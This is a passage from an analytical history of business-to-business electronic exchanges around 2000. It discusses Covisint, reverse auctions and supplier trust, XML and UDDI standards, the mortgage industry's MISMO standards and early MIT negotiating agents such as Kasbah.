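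If the survey's "participants" meant all the bidders, 85 per cent of the auctions ended with no bidder winning the business, and the suppliers had good reason to complain. But if the word meant only the 70 firms surveyed, other firms may have won many of those auctions. With six or seven equally strong bidders in each auction, each would win about 15 per cent of the time.

Makers of wooden pallets had similar complaints. The survey *Wood pallet suppliers' reaction to online reverse auctions* found that they did not get the benefits auction companies had promised. It also found drawbacks for buyers, including suppliers that raised their prices in retaliation and work that ended up back with the original supplier.

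Suppliers could trade elsewhere. A spokesman for the parts maker Dana told *B2B* that the company would keep using FreeMarkets for its own auctions until it had a compelling reason to switch (Petersen 2000). Volkswagen and BMW never joined Covisint, and General Motors and the American arm of DaimlerChrysler were building private systems of their own. Covisint did face the competition that had reassured the German authority, some of it from its own owners.

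Covisint was unprofitable even though the carmakers could bring their purchases to it. Within two years, it was taking in about $6 million a month and spending more than $10 million, according to The Auto Channel's *Covisent Gone* (2004). If it was still handling trade at the pace of early 2001, it was earning roughly 0.1 per cent of that trade's value, a twentieth of the share its founders had planned.

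Covisint sold its auction business to FreeMarkets at the end of 2003. In February 2004 the software company Compuware agreed to buy most of what was left, a web portal and a messaging service that could also carry EDI documents. Compuware and Covisint's *Asset Purchase Agreement* (2004) set the price at $8 million. The carmakers had invested an estimated $270 million at the start.

Compuware's chief executive, Peter Karmanos, told reporters that Covisint's founders had misjudged "the level of distrust that suppliers may have had for the auction business" (Waters 2004, *Compuware agrees to buy ailing Covisint*). He had just bought Covisint without its auction business, so he had a reason to blame the auctions. According to WardsAuto's *Covisint Lands With Compuware*, they had contributed significantly to Covisint's first profit. In the European survey, too, exchanges with auctions got 42 per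 cent of their revenue from transactions, compared with 17 per cent for those without. Large buyers evidently liked auctions enough to pay for them, and could press suppliers to take part. But suppliers were unlikely to bring other business to an exchange they associated with losing money.

The portal did much better as a way for firms to exchange information. By early 2004 it had more than 135,000 users from over 25,000 organisations.

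### Why large firms built private networks

AMR Research, a firm that advised companies on private networks, estimated that one cost between $50 million and $100 million, and recommended that any company with more than $1 billion in revenue start building one. For a very large buyer, this could still be cheaper than an exchange. A buyer with purchases of $5 billion a year would pay an exchange $100 million a year at a 2 per cent fee. At 0.25 per cent, the fee would be $12.5 million a year, and a private network would take four to eight years to pay for itself, without counting its running costs. Fees alone therefore do not explain why large firms preferred private networks.

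Control was probably as important. A firm with its own network can connect it to its planning software, so that a change in the production schedule goes straight to its valve supplier. It can also keep designs and prices from competitors and make decisions without other firms' agreement. Transora, a consortium exchange for consumer goods, had 49 investors, many of them fierce competitors, according to OpenText's *Ten Reasons the B2B e-Marketplaces Failed* (2009). OpenText has an interest in the argument because it sells software for private links between firms, but the difficulty of getting so many competitors to agree is plausible.

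Helper and MacDuffie gave a more general reason, which was that the internet made it cheaper for carmakers to deal with suppliers as they already did. American carmakers had traditionally replaced a bad supplier, while Japanese carmakers tended to keep the supplier and work on the problem together. Helper and MacDuffie called the first approach "exit" and the second "voice". Online auctions helped firms that wanted to switch suppliers, and shared designs and stock records helped those that wanted to stay. A carmaker could therefore save money at once without changing its approach. Malone and colleagues had expected cheaper coordination to push firms towards markets, but on Helper and MacDuffie's account it gave them little push in either direction.

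Helper also found that the programmers who wrote exchange software in California had a very theoretical idea of manufacturing. They were surprised to learn that many products cannot be described as easily as a shirt in a mail-order catalogue. When designs and demand keep changing, a carmaker mostly wants a supplier that will respond quickly, and it cannot buy that responsiveness through an auction.

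Private networks suited buyers better than suppliers, who might have to connect to a different system for every large customer. Car parts makers already paid for three sets of design software because Ford, General Motors and DaimlerChrysler had each chosen a different package. Covisint's founders had promised to spare them this duplication. But the firm that decided to build a private network got the benefits, while its suppliers paid much of the cost.

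### Did the exchanges simply run out of money?

In Computing's article *Chemdex fell through lack of user support*, Ventro's European president, John Thorpe, blamed nervous investors as well as shifting markets and an unrealistic business model. The timing is consistent with his point about investors, since share prices of internet companies began to collapse in spring 2000 and the closures followed. Three of the leading companies in the business, Ariba, Commerce One and VerticalNet, lost $49.7 billion in market value between March 2000 and early January 2001. In December 2000, one venture capitalist called the situation "a kind of nuclear winter". By April 2001, according to eWeek, the market for new share offerings, which was supposed to pay for many of the exchanges, had shut.

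On this view, exchanges needed years to attract enough trade and got only two or three. Day and Fein's history gives this some support, because a shakeout in earlier industries typically began 20 to 30 years after the first company entered. Ventro's complaint about the "rate" at which Chemdex was growing also suggests that trade was increasing, but too slowly for a company under pressure from its shareholders. Ventro lost $451.6 million in the last quarter of 2000, according to eWeek's *Bring Out The Dead*, and $382.5 million of that included the costs of closing its exchanges. It could not have sustained even the remaining loss of about $69 million a quarter for long.

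The exchanges had attracted little trade even when money was plentiful, and investors may have withdrawn partly for that reason. A sound exchange could also get by without much new money. Altra, for example, handled more than $2 billion of energy trades a month and expected to cover its costs by early 2001. It dealt in natural gas and electricity, which are easy to describe, employed a large sales force and worked with two big energy brokers. Most exchanges had left out the work of resolving mismatches between buyers and sellers. Braziel explained that when one firm wants to sell 200 units and another wants to buy 300, somebody has to deal with the difference.

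Covisint is a better test, since its owners were among the largest companies in the world. Their planned share offering never took place, but they could have kept paying for the exchange if they had wanted it. Instead, two of them built their own networks. SciQuest and Neoforma went through the same crash as Chemdex and survived by changing what they sold. The crash probably explains why so many exchanges closed within the same two years, and it may have closed some that would have found a niche, but it doesn't explain why established firms had sent them so little trade.

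Established traders had resisted electronic markets before the boom. In the Dutch flower auctions, buyers traditionally sat in a hall and watched a clock count down from a high price until one of them stopped it. In the early 1990s, one auction tried showing pictures on screens so that buyers could bid from elsewhere, but the experiment failed. Buyers found the pictures poor, and they missed what they learned by watching each other in the hall. Another failed experiment let growers of potted plants send only a sample to the auction and ship the rest directly to the buyer. The growers had extra packing work but didn't get better prices.

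An electronic auction that a flower importer started in 1995 did succeed. The established auctions had restricted foreign flowers, so growers in East Africa needed somewhere else to sell. Ajit Kambil and Eric van Heck studied these cases, none of which involved a stock-market crash, and concluded that a new electronic market fails if it leaves any important group of traders worse off.

The shipping line Maersk and the computer company IBM launched TradeLens in 2018 as a platform for sharing shipping documents and tracking containers. It did not require anyone to compete on price, and it had no obvious shortage of start-up money. Several of Maersk's largest competitors joined, although some in the industry had been reluctant to depend on a platform that a rival partly controlled. In November 2022 Maersk and IBM announced that they would close it. They said that the technology worked, but that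 the industry had not cooperated fully enough to make it commercially viable.

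## Trust between firms that had never traded

Suppose the pump maker finds a cheaper valve maker on an exchange. Before it orders, it needs to know who the firm is, whether the valves match their description and whether they will arrive on time. The valve maker normally ships on trade credit, so it needs to know whether the pump maker will pay. Each firm also has to consider how the other, or the exchange, might use what it learns about prices and volumes. Firms that have traded for ten years can answer most of these questions from experience, but an exchange had to find another way to answer them for firms that had never traded.

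### Quality that a contract cannot specify

A contract cannot cover everything a buyer wants from a supplier. A buyer and its valve supplier may both know whether the supplier has tried hard to improve a design, but neither could prove it in court. Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1993), in *From Vendors to Partners*, argued that this gives buyers a reason to limit the number of their suppliers, even when finding more costs very little.

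Suppose the valve maker could spend $30,000 studying how its valves fail inside the pump maker's pumps, and the improved valves would save the pump maker $100,000 in repairs. The contract does not cover the study, so the two firms would bargain over the saving afterwards. If the pump maker has only two suppliers, it cannot easily do without either, and the valve maker might get 40 per cent of the saving, or $40,000, through a higher price. The study would then be worth doing. If the pump maker has ten suppliers, it can threaten to move its orders, and the valve maker might get only 10 per cent, or $10,000. The valve maker can foresee that this would not cover the cost of the study, so it does not do the study.

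The pump maker keeps $60,000 of the saving with two suppliers and none of it with ten, so it would be better off with ten only if competition among them cut its bill by more than $60,000.

*Organizational Partnerships and the Virtual Corporation* (1997), also by Bakos and Brynjolfsson, sets out the buyer's choice of how many suppliers to use, *n*:

*buyer's gain = buyer's share of the value of suppliers' efforts − cost of dealing with n suppliers + fit of the best supplier*

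Adding a supplier improves the buyer's chance of finding a good fit, but it also adds the cost of dealing with that supplier and weakens every supplier's incentive to make an effort. In a numerical example, the best number of suppliers was 2.6 when effort did not matter and 1.5 when it mattered a great deal. When the cost of dealing with suppliers was set to zero, the best number was infinite if effort did not matter, but still only 2 if effort was important.

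Clemons and colleagues had also predicted fewer suppliers, partly because each new relationship costs money to set up. They made an exception for commodities and other easily specified goods, where they expected cheaper coordination to lead buyers to consider more suppliers. Better software could reduce the setup cost, but it would not remove the incentive problem that Bakos and Brynjolfsson described.

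Bakos and Brynjolfsson had limited evidence for their theory. They cited a finding that the average number of suppliers in the car industry fell by 25 per cent between 1983 and 1988, and they discussed the trend with about 30 managers at a one-day workshop. *Research Note—Information Technology, Contract Completeness, and Buyer-Supplier Relationships* (2006) called the evidence for falling supplier numbers anecdotal. Bakos and Brynjolfsson also acknowledged that firms might simply have been late to realise that quality affected their profits. Their model gives buyers a good reason to use few suppliers, but nobody knows how many buyers did so for that reason.

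### How auctions made suppliers suspicious

In a reverse auction, suppliers also had to trust the buyer. Sandy Jap, a marketing researcher at Emory University, followed six of these auctions between autumn 1999 and spring 2000. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Potential Pitfalls of E-Auctions* reported that the buyer in all six was a maker of car components, offering contracts worth $100 million in total for goods such as semiconductors and plastics. In three auctions, each supplier submitted one sealed bid. In the other three, suppliers could see their rivals' bids, though usually not who had made them, and respond at once.

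Jap surveyed the suppliers before and after the auctions, and 68 of the 154 bidders completed her questionnaires. They rated on a seven-point scale how far they suspected the buyer of behaviour such as lying or breaking promises. Average suspicion rose from 2.6 to 4.3 in the open auctions, but only from 2.4 to 2.8 in the sealed auctions, an increase that could be due to chance. The suppliers did not yet know who had won, so resentment at losing does not explain the rise in the open auctions.

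Suppliers in the open auctions suspected that the buyer was only testing market prices, that it had invited firms that could not do the work, or that it was placing fake bids itself. Jap had observed the auctions and knew none of this was true. The auctioneer had told the suppliers beforehand that the buyer could not bid and would choose a winner from among them, though not necessarily the lowest bidder.

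Suppliers had better reason to be suspicious elsewhere. Levi, Kleindorfer and Wu (2003) wrote that carmakers using Covisint seemed to treat the auction price as a starting point for further negotiation. The suppliers' association had made a similar complaint about auctions that ended without a contract. A supplier that hears such stories cannot easily tell whether its own customer is more honest. Charki and Josserand (2008) studied retail industry auctions in *Online Reverse Auctions and the Dynamics of Trust* and found that rumours and technical problems were important causes of distrust.

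The open auctions did not save the manufacturer clearly more than the sealed ones, so it seems to have gained little from the format that made suppliers more suspicious. Six auctions, each for a different type of product, are too few to settle which format saves more. But the rise in suspicion was large, and Jap measured it in the same suppliers before and after the auctions.

She also asked suppliers how willing they were to invest in training, equipment and tools specifically for this customer. She had expected the auctions to make them less willing, but the average rose from 4.1 to 4.9 in the sealed auctions and from 4.9 to 5.3 in the open ones. The second increase could be chance. Some suppliers hoped that a closer relationship would spare them from future auctions. Suppliers could evidently become more suspicious of a customer and still want its business, at least as of a week after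 the auction.

### What a firm gives away when it trades

Closer electronic links also meant sharing more information. A manager at the computer maker Digital Equipment told Bakos and Brynjolfsson that the company and its suppliers now had much more detailed data on future demand and possible cost savings. Sharing the data could make both sides more efficient, but if a supplier revealed a cheaper way to make a part, the buyer could demand a lower price. Bakos and Brynjolfsson thought that a buyer with few alternative suppliers could share such data more easily, because it lacked the bargaining power to take all the gains.

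An exchange created a further risk, because its operator could see who was buying what and at what price, and a firm's competitors might partly own a consortium exchange. Luomakoski cited research suggesting that buyers who feared their information would get into the wrong hands might prefer an independent exchange. But the same research found that some customers might avoid independent exchanges because those exchanges lacked expertise and financial backing. Other researchers found that suppliers worried about whether exchanges would survive.

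### Inspection

AUCNET, an electronic auction for used cars in Japan, persuaded dealers to buy cars they had not seen. It opened in 1985, ten years before FreeMarkets. Its own mechanics inspected each car and scored its condition out of ten, and dealers bid from screens in their offices. The car stayed on the seller's premises until it sold. In *Do Electronic Marketplaces Lower the Price of Goods?* (1998), Ho Geun Lee found that cars sold for more on AUCNET than in traditional auctions, partly because they were newer and in better condition. The price difference therefore does not measure the value of inspection alone, but dealers were willing to pay good prices for cars they knew only from a screen and a mechanic's report.

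The Dutch flower auction whose screen-based trading failed had shown buyers only pictures, whereas AUCNET gave its buyers an independent inspector's assessment of the goods.

However, inspection costs roughly the same for a cheap item as for an expensive one. A $100 visit from a mechanic would add little more than 1 per cent to the price of an $8,000 car, but 50 per cent to the price of a $200 box of spare parts. Inspecting goods also works only if they already exist. When the pump maker chooses a supplier for a valve to its own design, the pump maker has to inspect the factory instead, because nobody has made the valve yet.

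Many buyers vetted suppliers before their reverse auctions. According to Emory Business, they used anything from detailed questionnaires to site visits, and then invited only the suppliers that passed. Even when a bidder was new to the buyer, the buyer knew something about it by the time of the auction. If a visit and sample tests cost $5,000, they add 0.5 per cent to the cost of a $1 million contract, but they would not be worth doing for a single $1,000 order.

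### Ratings, escrow and guarantees

Most eBay sellers were too small to be worth visiting, so buyers relied on feedback from earlier customers, which took almost no effort to read. Ba and Pavlou (2002), in *Evidence of the effect of trust building technology in electronic markets*, noted that studies had produced conflicting results on whether such ratings created trust and raised prices. The effect of ratings is hard to isolate by comparing sellers, because those with good ratings may also write better descriptions or answer questions faster.

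Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem with an experiment. An established dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new names with little or no feedback. Buyers paid about 8 per cent more for the lots sold under his usual name. A new seller therefore accepts lower prices until it has built up a record. The experiment is good evidence because it measured what people paid, but postcards are cheap, and a buyer loses little if one is bad.

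Escrow protects a buyer's money by having a third party hold the payment until the buyer is satisfied with the goods. Pavlou and Gefen (2002), in *Building Effective Online Marketplaces with Institution-Based Trust*, surveyed 274 people who had bought through Amazon's auctions. Buyers trusted the sellers more if they thought the feedback system and the escrow service were effective. Their opinion of credit card guarantees made no significant difference.

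Amazon's buyers had reason to care about protection. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about internet auctions rose from 107 in 1997 to 10,700 in 1999, though the auctions were also growing fast. But Pavlou and Gefen asked about safeguards and trust in the same questionnaire, so a person who was generally happy with Amazon might have rated both highly. They also surveyed only people who already used the auctions, and only 18 per cent of those invited replied.

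*Institution-Based Trust in Interorganizational Exchange Relationships* (Pavlou, 2002) applied the same idea to B2B marketplaces. A marketplace could check firms before admitting them, monitor their transactions, collect feedback and bind members to legal agreements. A firm that trusted these arrangements would not need to know every other member.

Escrow suited consumers better than firms, because consumers usually pay before the goods arrive anyway. An industrial buyer on trade credit can withhold payment if something is wrong. With escrow, it may have to pay 40 days sooner, which on a $10,000 order at 8 per cent interest costs about $88 before any escrow fee. The seller gains more, because it knows the money is in escrow before it ships the goods.

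### Why critical parts were different

A refund covers the price of a part, but not the losses caused by a late or defective one. Suppose a new supplier offers a 5 per cent discount on a $10,000 order, and the buyer estimates that its deliveries are 1 percentage point more likely to fail than the current supplier's. Escrow would return the full price after a failure. The buyer's other losses would depend on what it had ordered.

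| | Office paper | Valves for the production line |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on price | $500 | $500 |
| Further losses if the delivery fails | $200 | $100,000 |
| Expected loss from the extra 1% risk | $2 | $1,000 |
| Net gain from switching | $498 | –$500 |

The buyer should try the new supplier for paper, but not for valves. To make the valves worth buying, the supplier would have to offer a discount of more than 10 per cent or convince the buyer that the extra risk was below 0.5 per cent. A rating would not be precise enough to show this unless the supplier had made hundreds of similar deliveries, and a firm that makes parts to order for a few customers rarely has. The supplier could promise to pay for a stoppage, but the buyer would then have to trust it to honour a claim for ten times the value of the order.

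According to Emory Business, Jap later found that existing suppliers often bid less aggressively in reverse auctions because they allowed for costs that newcomers had not noticed. A newcomer that wins because it missed these costs may lose money on the contract, and could then try to raise its price or cut corners. The buyer therefore has to work out whether an unfamiliar supplier bid low because it is efficient or because it misunderstood the job.

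### Distrust or lack of benefit?

A purchasing manager who says he does not trust an exchange may have no use for it. The two reasons are hard to distinguish in a survey, because "we don't trust it" is a respectable answer that needs no further explanation. Luomakoski collected many other explanations for the failures, from weak management to a lack of venture capital, so lack of trust may have been a minor one.

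*Reverse e-auctions* (Hartley, Duplaga and Lane, 2005) gives some support to this objection. The 47 purchasing organisations it studied cared more about getting lower prices than about finding new suppliers, and were more satisfied with the prices than with their supplier relationships. Better protection against unfamiliar suppliers will not bring a buyer to an exchange if the buyer mainly wants its current suppliers to charge less.

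Firms sometimes traded despite distrust. By 2003, researchers estimated that companies using reverse auctions were putting 10 to 15 per cent more business through them each year, according to Emory Business. *Online Reverse Auctions for Procurement of Services*, a thesis from Erasmus University in Rotterdam, says adoption soon slowed because of the negative effects of the competition. Both could be true if existing users held more auctions while fewer new companies began using them.

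Still, distrust and lack of benefit overlap as explanations. If a buyer wants an 8 per cent discount to try an unfamiliar seller, and the seller offers 5 per cent, the buyer could truthfully say either that it does not trust the seller or that the saving is too small. Safeguards help by reducing the discount the buyer demands, as long as they cost less than that reduction. They do not help with repeat orders from a supplier the buyer already trusts.

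## Standards for describing goods and sending orders

A pump maker that trusts a new valve maker still has to get its orders into the valve maker's computer. The two firms must agree on the format of the message, the codes that identify products, the units, the terms of sale and the sequence of steps. A clerk taking an order by phone can settle these by asking questions, but a program can only apply the rules its programmers gave it.

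Suppose both firms use the same message format, and the pump maker sends this order.

| Data in the order | What the pump maker means | How the valve maker's system treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Part: V200 | The current design, with a steel seal | An older valve with a rubber seal |
| Quantity: 50 | 50 valves | 50 boxes of ten |
| Price: 85.00 | $85 a valve, including delivery | $85 a valve, with freight extra |
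| Delivery: 03/04/2001 | 4 March | 3 April |

The valve maker's software accepts the order because every field contains the right kind of data. In April the pump maker receives 500 of the wrong valve, a month late, and a bill for the freight. A clerk who knew the customer would probably have questioned the quantity.

Common product codes would prevent the first mistake, but introducing them takes a lot of work. RosettaNet, a consortium of computer and electronics companies, wanted manufacturers to label their parts with universal product numbers. In Computerworld's *B2B XML Harder than Anticipated*, a vice-president of NEC Technologies called this daunting for a company with hundreds of thousands of parts.

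The firms also need to agree on what each message commits them to. Damodaran's *B2B Integration over the Internet with XML* describes RosettaNet's process for a purchase order. The buyer sends a request, and the seller's system has two hours to acknowledge it, confirming only that the message arrived and was in the correct format. The seller then has 24 hours from the request to accept each line of the order, reject it, or mark it as pending. Without such rules, the pump maker might treat the first reply as a promise to deliver, even though nobody at the valve maker had checked the stock.

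### 4,950 mappings or 100

A mapping is a set of rules for translating one firm's data into another's. If 100 firms each use their own format and all trade with each other, every pair needs a mapping, for a total of 4,950 (*n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* firms). If they all adopt one standard, each firm needs one mapping between its own system and the standard, for a total of 100. A new firm would add 100 mappings without the standard, but only one with it.

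Most firms trade with only a few others, so the saving is smaller in practice. If each of the 100 firms has ten trading partners, they need 500 mappings without a standard, and a standard cuts the work by 80 per cent instead of 98. An open exchange, where any buyer might deal with any seller, needs closer to the full 4,950 mappings. Exchanges therefore needed common standards much more than firms that kept ordering from the same suppliers.

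The saving also depends on everyone using the standard the same way. EDI had standard formats, but many large firms agreed separately with each partner on how to use them (Steinfield, Markus and Wigand, 2005, *Exploring interorganizational systems at the industry level of analysis*).

### Why firms wait

A standard can be good for an industry and still be a poor investment for the first firms to adopt it. Suppose the valve maker has 50 customers. Adopting a new standard costs it $30,000 and saves it $1,000 a year for each customer that also uses the standard. If only five customers do, the valve maker saves $5,000 a year and needs six years to recover its money. Once 40 customers use the standard, it saves $40,000 a year and recovers its money in nine months.

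The valve maker may do better to wait even if it is sure that its customers will eventually adopt the standard. By waiting a year it loses $5,000 in savings, but if better software and other firms' experience cut the cost of adoption to $20,000 in that time, it comes out $5,000 ahead. Its customers can make the same calculation, so all of the firms may put off adopting a standard that would benefit everyone.

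Someone also has to write the standard. Steinfield and colleagues treated this as a collective-action problem, in which firms benefit from a joint effort whether or not they contribute. The firms that send staff to meetings pay for the work, and their competitors can use the standard without paying. The contributors cannot sensibly exclude them, because a standard that few firms use is worth little.

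### The XML standards of 1999 to 2003

XML (Extensible Markup Language) is a way of labelling each piece of data in a document, so that a price, for example, sits between two tags that mark it as a price. Developers hoped that XML messages sent over the internet would be cheap enough for the small firms that had not adopted EDI. XML itself does not specify which labels to use or what they mean, so several groups wrote competing standards.

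| Standard | Main backers | What it covered | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDI (X12 and EDIFACT) | Industry committees and the United Nations | Orders, invoices and other documents | Widespread among large firms, rare among small ones |
| RosettaNet | Computer, electronics and chip companies | Product dictionaries, documents and the sequence of steps, for one sector | More than 3,000 documented implementations by 2004 |
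| ebXML | A United Nations trade body and the technology consortium OASIS | Messages, company profiles, registries and processes, for any industry | Some industries and public health services by 2006 |
| cXML | Ariba, a seller of purchasing software | Catalogues and orders | Mainly Ariba's customers and their suppliers |
| xCBL | Commerce One, Ariba's rival | Catalogues, orders and invoices | Mainly marketplaces that used Commerce One's software |

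Ariba and Commerce One had a commercial reason to promote their own formats. OASIS/CEFACT JMT's *e-Business Messaging Interchange Assessment* (2003) said that marketplaces had tried to enforce a single standard partly to keep connections simple and partly to lock participants in. A supplier whose customers used different marketplaces might then have to support several standards.

XML was still little used in computing and electronics in July 2001. *Still Just the Fax, Ma'am* (Supply & Demand Chain Executive, 2001) reports a survey of more than 185 information managers in those industries. XML carried fewer than 12 per cent of transactions, and only 20 per cent of companies took part in trading communities such as those of Ariba and Commerce One. Nearly half of businesses still used paper, floppy disks and faxes to communicate with customers and suppliers. Since these were technology companies,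 other industries had probably made even less use of XML and trading communities.

RosettaNet had the advantage of serving only one sector, but as its members approached a deadline of 6 June 2000 for their first working connections, its chief executive knew of no firm that had connected to more than five partners. The electronics manufacturer Solectron had spent several months on its first connection and expected later ones to take two or three months each. Its vice-president told Computerworld that winning over engineers, purchasing staff and managers was harder than the technology.

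By 2004 Damodaran, RosettaNet's chief technologist, had reported more than 3,000 implementations. He estimated that the true number was above 10,000 and that they carried several billion dollars of trade a year. The participating companies had annual revenues of more than $1 trillion, according to Cover Pages' *RosettaNet*, so they presumably still sent most of their orders by other means.

Damodaran acknowledged that cost was keeping small and medium-sized firms out unless a customer required them to join. Many companies also insisted on their own variations of the standard processes, as large firms had done with EDI, so a supplier with five such customers might need a separate mapping for each. XML messages were seven to ten times larger than the equivalent EDI messages, which strained firms' systems when they exchanged long forecasts.

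Customers' power over suppliers seems to have helped RosettaNet spread. In a survey of Malaysian electronics firms, *Adoption of interorganizational system standards in supply chains* found that firms were more likely to adopt it when their trading partners had more power, when trust was higher and when the products suited the standard. A large customer can get a supplier to stop waiting and adopt the standard by making it a condition of doing business, but this works best between firms that already trade.

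The founders of ebXML wanted to connect firms of any size, in any industry and any country. They started work in late 1999 and approved the first specifications in Vienna on 11 May 2001. *ebXML Standard is OKed* (Waters, 2001) reported that OASIS's chairman expected deployment "to accelerate quickly". In *Global Commerce* (2001), Naujok, who had chaired the project, and Berwanger said public demonstrations had established that even small enterprises could quickly set up systems to find partners and exchange data securely. The demonstrations tested only whether software from different vendors worked together, so they did not show whether firms would want to trade that way.

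On the fifth anniversary of the vote, participants in OASIS's mailing-list discussion *ebXML approval retrospective* argued about what they had achieved. A defender of ebXML pointed out that Norway used it for health insurance and Britain's National Health Service used it in its supply chain. A consultant answered that Naujok had hoped ebXML would let "anyone out of the blue" do business with anyone else. His impression, which he had not measured, was that about 1 per cent of that goal had been met. Both could be right, since a health service can use ebXML to exchange documents with organisations it already knows.

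Firms with working EDI links had little reason to replace them. OASIS/CEFACT JMT, a team promoting ebXML, scored nine ways of sending business messages on features such as security and error recovery. ebXML got 101 points, traditional EDI got 97 and fax got 44. Even ebXML's promoters found only a small advantage over EDI, so a firm could reasonably decide not to pay for the change.

XML was supposed to help small firms, but *Adoption of e-business functions* (Nurmilaakso, 2008), a study of 329 European companies, found that larger companies were more likely to have moved from EDI to XML. *e-Business Interoperability* (2005) had warned that ebXML offered much the same services as EDIFACT, the United Nations' version of EDI, and might likewise fail to reach small firms.

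### A public directory for programs

A common format does not help a buyer find suppliers. In 2000 Ariba, IBM and Microsoft proposed Universal Description, Discovery and Integration (UDDI), a specification for a public directory that programs could search. The directory was called the UDDI Business Registry. A valve maker would enter its name, its line of business and the technical details of its online ordering service. The pump maker's software would search for valve makers, read those details and connect to the service.

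Enthusiasts expected programs to choose new business partners without human involvement, according to the chapter *UDDI* in *Developing Enterprise Web Services*. The UDDI registry went live in spring 2001 on matching sites run by IBM and Microsoft. eWeek compared it to the yellow pages, but a co-author of the specification already thought the real value would come from private registries open only to selected partners.

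Kim and Rosu checked the registry every week between August 2003 and January 2004 for *A Survey of Public Web Services*. They found about 1,200 registered services, programs that other programs could call over the web. For about 67 per cent of them, the registry did not lead to a retrievable description of how to use the service. About 16 per cent of the rest were not running. That left roughly 330 working services of all kinds, so a purchasing program looking for valves would have been unlikely to find even one supplier. The number of services with a usable description fell slightly over the six months, although total registrations rose.

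IBM, Microsoft and SAP, which had joined as an operator, closed the registry on 12 January 2006. In OASIS's *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition*, they explained that the registry's primary goal had been to prove that UDDI software from different companies worked together. They said this goal had been "met and far exceeded", with more than 50,000 entries copied between sites. That number is hard to compare with Kim and Rosu's because an entry could be a company listing without a working service.

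In *UDDI Public Cloud Discontinued* (2005), the software consultant Tilkov agreed with another blogger that the operators' account was "pure revisionist history". In *UDDI R.I.P* (2010), he wrote that the registry had only ever contained test entries and other rubbish. This was an exaggeration, since some of the services worked, but he was right that the registry's stated purpose had changed. Testing had been one of the project's aims from the start, but its backers had promoted the registry as a way for businesses to find each other.

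*Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry*, a blog post from Microsoft, one of the operators, called the registry a "tragedy of the commons" because anyone could publish an entry and nobody had the funding to check entries or remove dead ones. The post guessed that other companies would run public registries for a fee and guarantee the quality of the listings.

Jason Bloomberg, an analyst at the research firm ZapThink, gave a different explanation in Computerwoche's *Microsoft, IBM, SAP discontinue UDDI registry effort*. He said companies do not form relationships automatically, because "there's always a human element". This was probably the larger problem for most industrial purchases, since buyers would still have had to vet suppliers even with an accurate directory.

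### How the mortgage industry agreed

American mortgage lenders had good reasons to want a standard. Steinfield and colleagues found that firms might enter the same loan data up to seven times, and that the industry used up to 30,000 different forms. One large mortgage bank had more than 200 people in a department for lost mortgages.

In January 2000 the mortgage industry's trade association set up the Mortgage Industry Standards Maintenance Organization (MISMO) to write XML standards. Steinfield and colleagues interviewed participants, sat in on meetings and read 25 years of trade articles to find out how competitors managed to agree. Any interested company could join, and teleconferences kept the cost of taking part low. Members elected the leaders of working groups and a governing committee that represented every part of the industry. Before joining a working group, members had to agree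 to provide any intellectual property in the standards free of charge.

MISMO also limited what its members had to agree on by standardising only the data that passed between firms, not their internal methods. It began with a dictionary, which grew to more than 3,400 terms, because members could agree on what a term meant without agreeing on the best way to process a loan.

MISMO's narrow scope does not by itself explain its progress, since RosettaNet had also restricted itself to dealings between firms. The mortgage industry had another advantage in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy loans from lenders. In 2003 they held or guaranteed roughly half of the $6.3 trillion that Americans owed on single-family homes, and nearly all lenders dealt with them directly or indirectly. They helped to launch MISMO and later promised to endorse its standards in their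 loan-approval systems. Lenders could then expect their most important trading partners to use the standards, so they had much less reason to delay adopting them.

A study for the trade association found that users of the standards saved $249 on each loan. Lenders received three-quarters of this, or about $187, so a lender that made 10,000 loans a year would gain almost $1.9 million. Yet only 40 per cent of the study's respondents were using the standards by 2005.

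Common standards also made it easier to change suppliers. One interviewee told Steinfield and colleagues that when seven or eight companies use the same standard, a customer who gets poor service from one can easily move to another. Malone and colleagues would have expected this, but easier switching also gives a supplier with captive customers a reason to resist a common standard.

Steinfield and colleagues studied one success, the mortgage industry, and did not compare it with an industry that failed to agree on standards, so they could not tell which of MISMO's choices mattered most. A mortgage is also easier to standardise than a valve, because it consists almost entirely of information. Even so, the work has taken decades. In September 2025 MISMO released a guide to replace inconsistent fee names with standard ones, and in a white paper the following May it was still explaining to the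 industry why it should use them (MISMO, 2026).

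## Software that shopped and haggled in the 1990s

The companies behind the UDDI registry wanted programs that could find trading partners. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab had been working since 1994 on programs that would also bargain with those partners. They called these software agents, meaning programs that take over a task from a person and keep running without constant instructions.

In *Agent-mediated electronic commerce* (1998), Guttman, Moukas and Maes divided a purchase into six stages: noticing a need, choosing a product, choosing a seller, negotiating, paying and taking delivery, and judging the result. Software agents of the time mostly helped with choosing a product, choosing a seller and negotiating. Pattie Maes, the MIT professor behind much of this work, thought online trade would change deeply only once people no longer had to take part in every stage.

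Guttman and colleagues expected the largest changes to come after industries agreed on standard descriptions of goods, merchants and payments. Agents would then form partnerships between firms that had never dealt with each other, bid for contracts together and disband afterwards, and markets would "approach perfect efficiency". They gave no date and admitted there was a long way to go. Others expected change sooner. The strategy+business article *Pattie Maes and Her Agents Provocateurs* described Maes's programs as "on the verge of turning retailing on its head". In *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000) at IBM expected billions of agents to be trading information and services within a decade, and thought this trade might become the dominant part of the world economy.

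### How Kasbah haggled

Kasbah was the MIT group's website for buying and selling second-hand goods through agents. A seller described the item and entered the price she hoped for, the lowest price she would accept and a deadline. She also chose how quickly her agent should lower its price. Chavez and Maes, in *Kasbah*, offered three curves, which amount to this rule:

*asking price = first price − (first price − lowest price) × (t/T)^k*

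Here *t* is the time that has passed and *T* is the time allowed. An "anxious" agent had *k* = 1 and lowered its price steadily. A "cool-headed" agent had *k* = 2, and a "greedy" one had *k* = 3 and barely lowered its price until near the deadline. Buying agents raised their offers in the same way, but their slowest setting was called "frugal".

Suppose a seller asks 60 for a mug and will go down to 30, while a buyer starts at 20 and will go up to 50. Both create their agents at 11 am with a deadline of 5 pm.

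| Time | Anxious seller asks | Anxious buyer offers | Frugal buyer offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 am | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 pm | 50 | 30 | 21 |
| 3 pm | 40 | 40 (deal) | 29 |
| 3.50 pm | 36 | – | 36 (deal) |

The frugal buyer saves 4 by waiting 50 minutes, but risks losing the mug to somebody else.

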